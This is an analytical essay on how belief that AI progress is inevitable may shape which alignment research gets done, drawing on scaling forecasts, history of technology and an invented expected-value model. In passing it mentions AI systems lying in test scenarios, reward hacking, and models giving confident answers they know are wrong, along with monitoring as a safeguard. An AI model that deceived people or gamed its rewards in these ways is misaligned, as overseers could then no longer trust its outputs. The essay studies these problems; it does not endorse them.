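# How inevitability narratives about AI progress shape which alignment research gets done

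## What it means to call AI progress inevitable, and what alignment research is

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend and avoid serious harm. Researchers disagree about which systems to study. One might put a recently released chatbot in a simulated office where lying would help it finish its task, and count how often it lies. Another might question whether anyone should build that kind of system, and work instead on a design that has no goals to lie for, or one with mathematically provable limits. The first researcher may argue that companies will keep building larger models whatever anyone does, so someone should learn to make them safe. The second would object that a field that assumes this will never find out what alternatives were possible.

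The tester's reason is a short version of an inevitability narrative, a public account in which no one's choices can change the path or speed of AI progress. Critics think such narratives narrow alignment research to repairing whatever the largest companies build. Defenders think the narrative is largely true, and that research on the systems that will exist is the most useful kind. The two sides disagree partly about AI and partly about whether the belief influences which research gets done or just accompanies work that people would have done anyway.

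### The systems, and the research on them

The dispute is about frontier systems, the most capable AI models of their time, which companies train with very large amounts of computing power. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed an enormous body of text through a network of adjustable numbers and tune the numbers until the network is good at predicting what comes next. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other techniques in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this simple process produces. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developers' software strengthens the behavior that scores well. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), credits this stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with teaching models to solve science problems, write code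 and act as helpful, honest assistants. Scaling means improving AI mainly by applying known methods with more computing power, more data and larger models.

Alignment research is older than these systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the philosophical writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines far more intelligent than people, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that turned the worry into five technical problems:

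- negative side effects (damage on the way to a goal)
- reward hacking (a good score without the job done)
- scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot cheaply check)
- safe exploration (trying new things without disaster)
- robustness to distributional shift (behaving well in situations unlike the training data)

None of the five is specific to language models.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is a later and narrower agenda. It sets out how Google DeepMind plans to handle misalignment, defined as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. Its example is a system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, even though the system has the information that they are wrong. The first line of defence is better supervision during training, which should produce a model without bad goals. If that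 fails, monitoring and restricted access should limit what the model can do. The plan covers large models trained by today's standard method, up to systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This is frontier-focused alignment research, which takes current frontier systems and their successors as given and tries to make them safe. The designer with the provable system is working on an alternative development path, a way of building AI other than scaling general-purpose models and agents.

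### Three claims in one word

People who call AI progress inevitable may mean any of three things.

Calling AI progress inevitable can mean three things. The first is a forecast that scaling will keep working, so that more computing power and data continue to produce more capable systems. The second is that no other design can compete with scaled general-purpose models, so anyone who builds something else will lose. The third is that no company or government, nor all of them together, can stop AI progress or slow it much. This third claim is the closest to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it.

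A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject technological determinism but describe a future with AI far more advanced than today's. They reconcile the two by distinguishing the invention of methods, the building of applications, and adoption, each of which moves at its own pace. A better model does not determine when hospitals start using it, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades.

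Conflating the claims can also mislead people who study the narratives. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a manifesto-like text from each of three camps: people who fear extinction, people who want to speed AI up, and critics of its present harms. It concludes that all three camps present AI's path as predetermined. But by the paper's own account, the extinction text, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for an international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. The institute presumably does not think a halt is impossible. Its forecast is conditional, about what superintelligent AI would do if somebody built it. The critics' text fits the paper's conclusion even less well, since the paper itself describes them as treating AI as something people can reshape or refuse.

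### How the forecast has fared

The forecast has done well, and better than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. Superforecasters (people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public fell furthest short. AI experts came closer but were still too slow. Company leaders were too optimistic, though only a little: a reader who stretched their "six months" to somewhere between six and 18 would have done fairly well. These are some of the misses:

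| What people predicted | Prediction | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
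| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Some predictions were accurate or overestimated the pace of change. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Events have moved at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme.

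In March 2025, Todd argued that four drivers of AI progress would all keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation while the model answers, and software that lets a model act as an agent. So far they have. Including all four matters, because someone who used "scaling" in 2023 to mean only bigger pretraining runs would have a much patchier record of prediction. The clearest evidence for that comes from OpenAI.

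In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), log-perplexity is −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. Lower values mean better predictions. Undoing the logarithm gives the perplexity, and a perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as unsure as someone calling a coin toss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the nonprofit evaluator METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity itself went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14%.

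Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, read the data as confirming the title. That is right for 2026, but the earlier part of the curve is odder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score nearly the same despite being almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must have come almost entirely from later stages of training and from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Similarly, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain due to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that progress sped up on three of its four measures at about the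 time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

The significance of the 2026 break is less clear. A pseudonymous forum writer, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the drop may only reflect the company fixing this problem and applying two years of accumulated research at once. gw offers this as the default explanation rather than an established fact, and it seems a fair default for a curve from a single company. Mowshowitz also raises the possibility that the shape is an artefact of measurement, though he thinks it probably isn't; OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small. METR's researchers have also found that two broader capability indices show no matching break, according to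 Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

The strict version of the forecast, that known methods plus more computing power are enough, has a mixed record because some of the progress came from new methods. The loose version is that companies will keep getting much more capable systems out of large trained networks, whether through known methods or new ones. Almost everyone who bet against the loose version has been wrong. Defenders of frontier-focused research mostly need only the loose version to be true.

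### What a good forecast leaves open

Todd's figures compare scaled models with what people expected of scaled models, and none of this evidence compares scaling with other approaches. Testing whether another design could compete would require giving it comparable money, talent and time. A small project that lags behind a very large one is weak evidence about the designs. Still, each success of scaling raises the performance that a rival must match, and that level is now rising quickly. This gives the claim about paths some support, but not much.

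The forecast is even less informative about human choice. A scaling trend predicts roughly how good a model a company will get for a given amount of training spending, not whether the company has to spend the money. The speed that Todd and METR measured depends on both what the technology returns and what people decided to put in, and the data can't separate the two because nobody with the power to slow things down did so in that period. If gw is right, a company's failures even caused the visible flat stretch in OpenAI's own curve. But the same episode also supports the other side, since capabilities kept rising through reinforcement learning while pretraining nearly stood still. That is a problem for anyone hoping to slow AI by blocking one route. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss figures partly to argue for pacing, meaning deliberate limits on the speed of capability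 gains so that safety work can keep up. He evidently expects rapid progress and also thinks developers could agree to hold it back.

### What would show that the narrative shapes research

To show that belief in inevitability explains why alignment researchers study frontier systems, a critic must establish three things. First, the people who choose the topics hold the belief and haven't merely been exposed to texts that express it. Second, they use it in their decisions, for example as a stated reason in a research agenda or a criterion in a funder's call for proposals. Third, they would have decided differently without it. The third is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe how the field would have developed without the belief.

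The Google DeepMind agenda is a good test case because Shah and colleagues state their premises. They see no fundamental barrier that would stop the current kind of AI system from surpassing human level, and they find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They therefore want safety measures that a company could apply at short notice, and focus on ones that fit today's training process. They accept that some other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time.

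Here a belief about the future plainly affects a decision about research. The belief is a hedged forecast, though, and none of the paper's four background assumptions is that nobody could slow AI down. The paper also cannot show what research the team would have done without that belief. Google DeepMind builds frontier systems, so a safety team there would have good reason to study them even if its members expected governments to halt the next generation.

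Texts alone are more limited evidence. Oldenburg and Papyshev read one document per camp. Those documents are evidence of what prominent groups write, and Oldenburg and Papyshev claim only that such narratives could reach policy.

At least four other explanations could account for the same concentration on frontier systems without the narrative, and evidence could contradict each of them.

- Tractability: a researcher can run an experiment on an existing model this week and learn that the idea was wrong, which is much harder with a design that nobody has built. If this is the main cause, researchers who think AI can be slowed should choose frontier-focused work about as often as those who think it cannot.
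- Access to models: people study what they can get hold of. Topics should then shift when companies open or close access, even if nobody's beliefs have changed.
- Commercial usefulness: a model that follows instructions and does not deceive customers is a better product, so companies will pay for research that delivers one. The concentration should be weaker among funders with nothing to sell.
- A shortage of people able to assess or do other work: a funder might gladly pay for mathematical guarantees and find few applicants, and nobody qualified to judge them. Money on offer for alternatives should then go unspent, or go out slowly.

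These four rival explanations partly overlap with the belief that AI progress is inevitable. An approach that needs fifteen years of work is hopeless if powerful systems arrive by 2030 but reasonable if governments slow AI development, so a judgement that it is "not tractable" may depend on a view about whether anyone will slow it. A shortage of specialists today may exist because funders decided ten years ago that the specialism had no future. A study that ignores the rival explanations will overstate the narrative's influence, but one that holds all four constant may remove part of the effect it is meant to measure.

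## How a belief about the future can steer research

A belief about the future can steer research even if it is false and does nothing to bring that future about. For example, someone who expects companies to keep scaling may study frontier systems for that reason, and this may have no effect on what the companies do. Critics of the inevitability narrative usually make the stronger claim that the belief draws effort onto one path, the effort improves that path, and the improvement then looks like proof that the belief was right. Historians, sociologists and economists were debating parts of this claim long before language models existed, and the influence their theories assign to the belief ranges from a great deal to almost none.

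### The case that technology has a fixed course

The classic modern defense of technological determinism is *Do Machines Make History?* by the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967). He starts from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist. He then asks whether technologies arrive in a fixed order and whether a technology imposes a particular kind of society. On the first question, he argues that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because it is the next stage on the only path technology can take, and that no society can reach nuclear power before it has mastered electricity.

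Heilbroner's evidence that technologies develop in a certain order is that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology makes no sudden leaps (nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700), and that scientists can predict in general terms what will be possible 25 or even 50 years ahead. He argues that there should be such an order because people can't build a technology until they have the necessary knowledge and industrial capacity. Hero of Alexandria designed a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large iron cylinders cast with some precision, and Watt and Boulton still struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Heilbroner admits that none of this proves his claim, but he thinks it makes the claim worth investigating.

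Even if he is right about the order in which technologies arrive, that order doesn't make any particular technology inevitable. Nobody could have trained a large language model without powerful computers and a huge stock of digital text, but it doesn't follow that everyone who has both must train one, or that no other design is possible. Heilbroner's own examples leave room for choice. Manufacturers in France and then England introduced interchangeable parts, but the system didn't catch on in either country for lack of government and market interest. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labor was expensive and there were no guild traditions.

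Although he is a determinist, he argues that technology feels like an outside force in a particular historical period, when markets and science have unleashed technical change and the institutions for guiding it are "still rudimentary". He says the problem will last until the public has far more control over technology than it did in 1967. On this account, people experience technology as inevitable partly because the institutions for guiding it are weak, and those institutions can change.

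### One word, several claims

Scholars have since tried to pin down what "determinism" means. In a chapter of the 1994 collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, Bruce Bimber separates three accounts:

- Normative: technology escapes control because people have stopped judging it by anything but technical standards such as efficiency.
- Unintended consequences: nobody controls the effects of technology because nobody can foresee them.
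- Nomological: laws connect technological causes to social effects, whatever anyone wants.

Bimber accepts only the nomological account as real determinism. He rejects the normative account because it depends on attitudes, which people could change, and the account based on unintended consequences because someone who can't foresee the result of a choice still has a choice. He concludes that a theory of history strict enough to count as nomological would be implausible. Most claims that nobody can stop AI would also fail his test, because they rest on what companies and governments want and how little they trust one another. They are claims about politics, and may still be correct.

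Wyatt (2008), in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism*, distinguishes four kinds of technological determinism, partly by how people use the idea. Descriptive determinism is an account of how technology develops and affects society, and it can be true or false. Methodological determinism is a rule that scholars start with the technology a society has and work outward. Normative determinism, which is close to Bimber's account of the same name, is the view that technology has become so large and complex, or so detached from politics, that people no longer hold it to account. Justificatory determinism is a reason somebody gives for a decision, as when an employer announces that new machines leave no choice but to cut jobs. Wyatt complains that determinism "absolves us from responsibility for the technologies we make and use", in a passage collected in STS Infrastructures'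 *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?* (2019). But she also tells her colleagues that they can't ignore the idea and hope it will disappear.

Leaders sometimes use inevitability to justify decisions they have already made. Leonardi and Jackson (2004) studied how leaders of high-tech organizations explained mergers and other changes to the public. These leaders said that technology made the changes inevitable, and so avoided taking responsibility for their own decisions. A narrative that accompanies a research choice may likewise have come after it. If so, removing the narrative would change how people explain the choice but not the research itself.

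### The reply from social shaping

In their *Introductory essay* to a collection on the social shaping of technology, the sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) divide technological determinism into parts. One part is a theory of society, which holds that technology changes how people live, and they think this is partly true. The historian Lynn White credited the stirrup with creating feudalism, because it made mounted combat effective but so expensive that society had to reorganize to support an elite of knights. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that this may have happened among the Franks, but the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England.

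Technological determinism holds that technology changes by itself or simply follows science. MacKenzie and Wajcman reject this outright and think it does harm by encouraging a passive attitude, in which people ask how to adapt to technical change and forget to ask how to shape it. Critics now say almost the same thing about alignment research. Dotson (2015) connects determinism to the undemocratic politics of "permissionless innovation", a slogan popular in Silicon Valley. But MacKenzie and Wajcman assert that determinism makes people passive without measuring the effect. Their essay gives plenty of evidence about what shaped particular machines, but hardly any about how determinist beliefs affect the people who hold them.

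The evidence about machines is good, though. One of the best cases, from the historian Thomas Hughes, is the German chemical company I. G. Farben. The firm and its predecessors learned to make ammonia by combining chemicals with hydrogen at high pressure, then used similar methods to make wood alcohol, and finally gasoline from coal. The American company Du Pont also took up the ammonia and wood alcohol processes but did not go on to gasoline, so the progression was less natural than it looks in hindsight. The difference was largely political, because the German state wanted to be independent of foreign raw materials in wartime. Similarly, American and Soviet engineers both started from the German V-2 rocket after 1945 and ended up with significantly different missiles.

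MacKenzie and Wajcman also answer Heilbroner's point about simultaneous discovery. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had made the same point in 1922, when they asked whether the steamboat was not inevitable once people had the boat and the steam engine. MacKenzie and Wajcman write that inventions that seem identical often turn out, on closer inspection, to differ in important ways.

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker use the term "interpretative flexibility" to mean that different groups can understand the same machine differently, and can even disagree about whether it works. In their standard example, athletic young men saw the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s as fast and daring, while many other people saw it as dangerous, so the two groups meant different things by "a better bicycle." Pinch and Bijker conclude that machines work because the relevant groups have accepted them. MacKenzie and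 Wajcman think this gives too little weight to the physical world, and their objection seems right, since a bridge can collapse even if everyone has accepted it. But they keep the useful idea that historians should explain why a machine works and not treat its working as the explanation of its success. If someone says that scaled models won because they work, a full explanation should also cover how much money and talent went into making them work.

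### Free choices and a constrained result

A determinist can accept all of these case studies and still object that they are too small. I. G. Farben made gasoline from coal, but ordinary oil has since outcompeted the synthetic kind almost everywhere. The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed this kind of objection into a full argument in 2015. He observes that critics mostly use "technological determinism" as an insult, when it could be a serious claim with conditions attached. His main condition is scale. At a small scale and over a few years, people shape technology much as the sociologists describe, but the pattern may still be close to fixed over decades and across many competing societies.

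He proposes military and economic competition as the mechanism. Companies and states try out different technologies for many reasons, including bad ones. Those whose technologies make them richer or stronger in war expand or conquer others, while the rest copy them, shrink or disappear. After enough rounds, the technologies in use are the ones that bring wealth and power, even if nobody preferred that outcome and everyone chose freely along the way. Similarly, mutations are random, but natural selection has produced eyes many times.

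MacKenzie and Wajcman concede much of this. They write that market competition makes technical change inevitable for firms that want to survive, and that the threat of war similarly forces it on states. Their best example of a society that did things differently is the Soviet Union. Soviet planners rewarded factory managers for the quantity they produced each quarter, so managers avoided large innovations that would interrupt production. A reform in 1965 tied rewards to profit but left prices fixed, which made old products the most profitable ones and slowed innovation further. This shows that societies can arrange economic incentives differently. But MacKenzie and Wajcman also say that the results contributed to the Soviet collapse, so the example probably supports Dafoe's argument more than theirs.

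On this model, competition makes it hard for a single company or country to hold AI back alone. It is less of an obstacle to alternative development paths. Selection favors whatever brings an advantage, so a design with proved limits could survive if customers or armies valued the proof enough to make up for any loss in performance. Selection also takes time, and MacKenzie and Wajcman point out that when technology changes quickly, a strategy may stop working before the market has finished rewarding it. Finally, selection depends on rivalry, which an enforceable agreement would reduce. Whether the main AI powers could reach such an agreement is a political question outside the scope of the general theory.

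In Dafoe's theory, belief in inevitability has hardly any causal effect. If rivals would have built frontier systems anyway, alignment researchers who believe in inevitability are simply right, and changing their minds would do little to change which systems exist. Other theories give the belief a causal role.

### When an expectation makes itself true

The standard example of a self-fulfilling expectation is a bank run, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948. Customers come to believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because they did. This can happen because a bank's survival depends on its customers. Expecting rain may lead people to buy umbrellas, but it can't make it rain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies the idea of self-fulfilling expectations to AI. Anyone who claims that AI progress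 is self-fulfilling has to show that people's beliefs affect its path, and whose beliefs do. A large investor is more like a depositor, whose beliefs can affect the outcome, while a researcher with no influence over what companies build may only be able to prepare for it, like someone buying an umbrella.

Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who study expectations in technology, describe a slower version. Researchers first promise that a technology will soon be able to do something valuable. If enough people accept the promise, funders and managers put it on their agendas, and money and talent move toward it. The promise then becomes a requirement that the technology reach a certain performance by a certain date. Teams that fall behind work hard to catch up, often successfully, and their progress appears to confirm the original promise. Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on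 a chip will keep doubling at a regular interval, is a familiar example. Chip companies planned their investments around it for decades, though MacKenzie and Wajcman note that people often treat it as close to a law of nature.

MacKenzie's book *Inventing Accuracy* traces one case, the steady improvement in the accuracy of nuclear missiles during the Cold War. According to the American Physical Society's review of the book, APS (1994), the accepted wisdom was that technological imperatives drove much of the arms race. MacKenzie asks whether there was such an imperative. In his account, the engineer Charles Stark Draper promoted guidance systems that relied on gyroscopes and other sensors inside the missile, so they needed no outside signal that an enemy could jam. These systems could also become ever more precise. Draper had to persuade the military that it needed them. Once it agreed, laboratories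 and companies spent decades removing smaller and smaller errors. Each generation of missiles was more accurate than the last, which made greater accuracy look like the natural direction of the technology.

MacKenzie's best evidence against a natural direction comes from airliners, which used closely related equipment. Airlines wanted it to be reliable and cheap, and had little reason to pay for more accuracy once it could guide a plane across an ocean, so accuracy improved much less there. MacKenzie concludes that a technological trajectory is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, which continues because people expect it to and invest on that basis.

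This account of how the trajectory was made is persuasive, but it is harder to say how much of the trajectory was due to belief. Parts of the US military wanted to destroy Soviet missile silos, which takes great accuracy, and presumably would have paid for it whether or not anyone thought accuracy was inevitable. The comparison with airliners shows that demand mattered, but it doesn't separate what customers wanted from what they expected. Any attempt to explain alignment research by a narrative has the same problem, because companies both expect and want more capable models.

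Confident expectations often fail, even when they attract a lot of money. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes the self-acting spinning mule, which nineteenth-century British mill owners hoped would free them from their skilled and often defiant spinners. Andrew Ure called it a creation destined to restore order among the industrious classes. That promise persuaded owners to buy the machines, but the spinners in Lancashire kept their jobs, built a strong union and won standard wage lists. When a different technique, ring spinning, came to New England, people likewise promoted it as a cure for the obstreperous workers who minded the mules.

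A forecast can even defeat itself by provoking people to prevent what it predicts. Jedlička criticizes recent scenarios in which AI gradually takes power away from humanity for including feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out the resistance that such a future might provoke. Some forecasters want that resistance. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses a 2025 video in which US senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could wipe out the working class, presumably hoping that this could be prevented. Jedlička's argument is theoretical and illustrated with historical analogies, but it identifies why inevitability narratives might have an effect of their own. People have less reason to act if they hear that something will happen whatever they do than if they hear that it will happen unless they stop it.

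### How an early lead becomes permanent

Path dependence makes self-fulfilling expectations harder to correct, because people often can't go back and choose the alternative. The economist Brian Arthur argued that many technologies have increasing returns to adoption, meaning the more people use one, the better it gets. Engineers learn by making it, users find its faults, and inventors work on its weak points. A rejected technology gets none of this attention and falls further behind.

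Arthur's model shows how chance can decide which of two technologies wins, even when nobody makes a mistake. Technologies A and B compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose that an adopter gets 10 points from the technology they prefer, 8 points from the other, and an extra 0.1 points for each earlier adopter of whichever one they choose. Adopters will then choose the technology they like less once it is more than 20 adopters ahead, because the bonus outweighs their two-point preference. Until then, everyone follows their own taste, so the lead changes at random. One technology is certain to get more than 20 adopters ahead eventually, after about 440 adopters on average with these numbers, but nobody can predict at the start which one it will be. From then on, every newcomer chooses the leader.

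The usual real-world examples are nuclear reactors and the QWERTY keyboard, which was designed to stop the keys of mechanical typewriters from jamming and has outlived the typewriter. But the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that the evidence for a better keyboard is ambiguous at best. If a rival technology really is superior, they argue, somebody can profit by selling it below cost until it catches on, or a government can subsidize it. Military money, for example, supported solid-state electronics while older valves were still better by most commercial standards.

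MacKenzie and Wajcman take a middle position that fits AI well. People will often find a way to switch to a clearly better alternative, but when nobody knows how good an alternative could become, the low-risk choice is to improve what already exists. Most alternatives to scaling are uncertain in this way. The same thing can happen in alignment research. Software tools, standard tests and experienced colleagues accumulate around frontier models, and a researcher who moves to a different kind of system leaves most of them behind.

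### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these ideas fit together. All of its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose alignment research on the frontier path has a 0.1 probability of success, and research on an alternative path has a 0.3 probability, perhaps because the alternative is a safer design. Success on either path is useful only if the world takes that path. If p is the probability that the world takes the frontier path, frontier research is worth 0.1 × p and alternative research is worth 0.3 × (1 − p).

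Someone who thinks the frontier path is 95% likely gets an expected value of 0.095 for frontier research and 0.015 for the alternative. Frontier research is worth about six times as much, even though the alternative is three times as likely to succeed on its own terms. Someone who puts the frontier path at 60% gets 0.06 and 0.12, and should work on the alternative. The choice flips at 75%. So two researchers who agree about every technical question can reasonably choose opposite careers because they disagree about what companies and governments will do. This is the defenders' argument, and its logic is valid.

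If researchers believe the figure is 95% when it is really 60%, they do work worth 0.06 instead of 0.12, a loss of 0.06. If they believe it is 60% when it is really 95%, they do work worth 0.015 instead of 0.095, a loss of 0.08. With these numbers, believing too little in inevitability is worse than believing too much, though critics tend to focus on the danger of believing too much.

So far, p, the probability that the world takes the alternative, has been something researchers can estimate but not change. Now suppose that their work affects p, because results attract investors, persuade governments or show that a design is practical. Let x be the share of alignment researchers who work on the alternative, and let p = 0.05 + 0.4x. One researcher's choice barely changes x, so each researcher takes x as given and picks the more valuable work.

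| Share of researchers on the alternative | Chance that the world takes the alternative | Value of frontier research | Value of alternative research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5% | 0.095 | 0.015 |
| 25% | 15% | 0.085 | 0.045 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 75% | 35% | 0.065 | 0.105 |
| 100% | 45% | 0.055 | 0.135 |

When everyone works on the frontier, or everyone works on the alternative, anyone who switches is worse off. Both situations are therefore stable, and the tipping point between them is at one half. The researchers are also right about the world in both cases. If they believe the frontier path is 95% likely and act on that belief, it becomes 95% likely, much as the belief that a bank will fail causes the run that makes it fail in Merton's example.

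The field would do better if everyone worked on the alternative, with an average value of 0.135 per researcher instead of 0.095, but nobody has a reason to switch first. The average falls as the first researchers switch, reaches its lowest point when 37.5% have switched, and returns to its starting level only at 75%. Persuading a few people to switch would therefore make things slightly worse, unless most of the others eventually followed. A large funder who could move many researchers at once would be much better placed to bring about the change.

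This result depends on the 0.4, which measures how strongly research effort affects which path is taken. If it falls to 0.1, the alternative never has more than a 15% chance. Even with every researcher working on the alternative, research on it is worth 0.045 and frontier research 0.085, so frontier work is always the better choice and the second stable situation disappears. With the other numbers fixed, the belief in inevitability is correct for practical purposes whenever this value is below 0.2. Above 0.2, it is correct only as long as enough people hold it.

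The example leaves out several things that would weaken the result. Some research is useful on both paths. The first few people on a neglected topic probably achieve more than the thousandth person on a popular one, which would favor a mixture. The real effect may also be small, because x counts alignment researchers, while it is mostly executives, investors and governments who decide what to build. A critic could answer that those people listen to researchers about what is possible, which may be true but has to be shown.

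### What each side should expect to find

The dispute is therefore about how much research effort can change the path of AI, and much of the obvious evidence doesn't help settle it. Both sides should expect researchers who think frontier systems are inevitable to work on those systems, because that is the sensible choice for someone with that belief, whether research effort can change the path a lot or only a little. A survey that found this correlation would support neither side. It would be evidence only against the view that the belief has no effect on which topics researchers choose.

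Defenders of the inevitability view should expect attempts to change AI's course to have little effect. On this view, a large funded program on an alternative design would produce papers and perhaps a good prototype, but companies would still build what they had planned. If governments agreed to slow AI down, competition would erode the agreement, as Dafoe's argument would suggest, and researchers who had moved to slower projects in the meantime would regret it.

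Critics should expect effort to attract more effort. Early support for an alternative would improve it, the improvement would attract researchers whom nobody paid to switch, and after some point the subsidy could end without the work collapsing. Critics should also expect to find frontier researchers who would prefer to work on something else but stay because everyone else does. It would be easy to ask researchers which topic they would choose if half of their field had already moved to the alternative. In the example with the strong pull, switching becomes worthwhile once more than half have moved. With the weak pull, researchers should choose the same topic as they do now.

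If talk of inevitability is only a justification, as it was for the managers Leonardi and Jackson studied, a researcher or company that stops believing in inevitability should carry on with the same projects. They would give a new reason for the work, such as access to the models or demand from customers.

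## What researchers, companies and critics have written about inevitability

People may make up their stated reasons after a decision, as the managers in Leonardi and Jackson's study did. A written argument is still worth reading closely because it shows which belief its author relied on and how strong that belief had to be. Arguments for frontier-focused alignment research rely less on inevitability than critics suggest, and the texts that assert inevitability most strongly are mostly about other subjects.

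### Researchers' reasons for studying frontier systems

In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano, who later led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, published the essay *Prosaic AI alignment*. "Prosaic" AI is his name for human-level AI that people build with roughly the methods they already have, mainly large neural networks and reinforcement learning, without learning anything fundamental about how intelligence works. He argued that people might be able to build such a system, that they wouldn't know how to align it, and that building it wouldn't necessarily teach them how. He also argued that researchers could start on the problem immediately, because it depended little on engineering details that were still unknown. He concluded that prosaic AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

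This argument depends on only a weak version of the forecast that scaling works. Prosaic AI had to be plausible enough to prepare for, at a time when the typical AI researcher expected human-level AI to be decades away. Christiano did not need to claim that other designs would lose or that governments couldn't stop AI. Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. He replied that nobody could be confident of that yet, and that good evidence of infeasibility would be useful. Much of his case rests on tractability, which is one of the rival explanations for why the field studies frontier systems. Anyone who blames inevitability narratives for the field's turn to neural networks has to explain why one of the best-known early arguments for that turn doesn't rely on them.

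Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of alignment research, proposed "nearcasting" in 2022. Nearcasting means answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world much like today's. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, a fictional company called Magma expects to be able to build such a system within a year. It has between six months and two years to make the system safe before somebody else deploys one. Karnofsky works through what Magma could do, such as having AI systems check one another or reading a model's internal states.

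Karnofsky can plan around his scenario without believing that it will happen, but supposing it still affects which research looks useful. Because Magma has rivals close behind it, the post's answers are limited to things that one company can do to one large model in under two years, which rules out a design that needs ten years of mathematics. Karnofsky partly corrected for this in a companion post, which adds an imaginary international agency that regulates AI developers. A funder could easily remember only the first post.

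In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained why a company that worries about AI would build it. Anthropic argued that scaling had improved models predictably, so AI might have a very large impact within a decade. It also argued that safety researchers need to study frontier models, because the most serious failures might appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models.

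The same document is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can stop AI. Anthropic describes a pessimistic scenario in which alignment is impossible, and promises in that case to gather evidence and warn the world's institutions so that they can prevent the development of dangerous systems. It also reports that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it, and that it generally doesn't publish capabilities work because it doesn't want to speed up progress. Anthropic would have had no reason to hold back the model or the research if it thought the pace of progress was fixed.

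Anthropic came closer to an inevitability narrative in January 2026, in the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. It calls its strategy a calculated bet that if "powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. The sentence is conditional, but Anthropic presumably believes the condition, since it has staked its existence on it. "Regardless" could mean regardless of what Anthropic does, or regardless of what anyone does. The bet depends only on the first meaning, that Anthropic's rivals would carry on if Anthropic closed. That claim is much easier to defend, and it leaves open whether governments could slow every company at once. Anthropic seems to think they could, or at least that someone should try. In the same document, it supports efforts to pace the frontier and writes that a wiser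 and better coordinated civilization would probably be developing AI with more caution.

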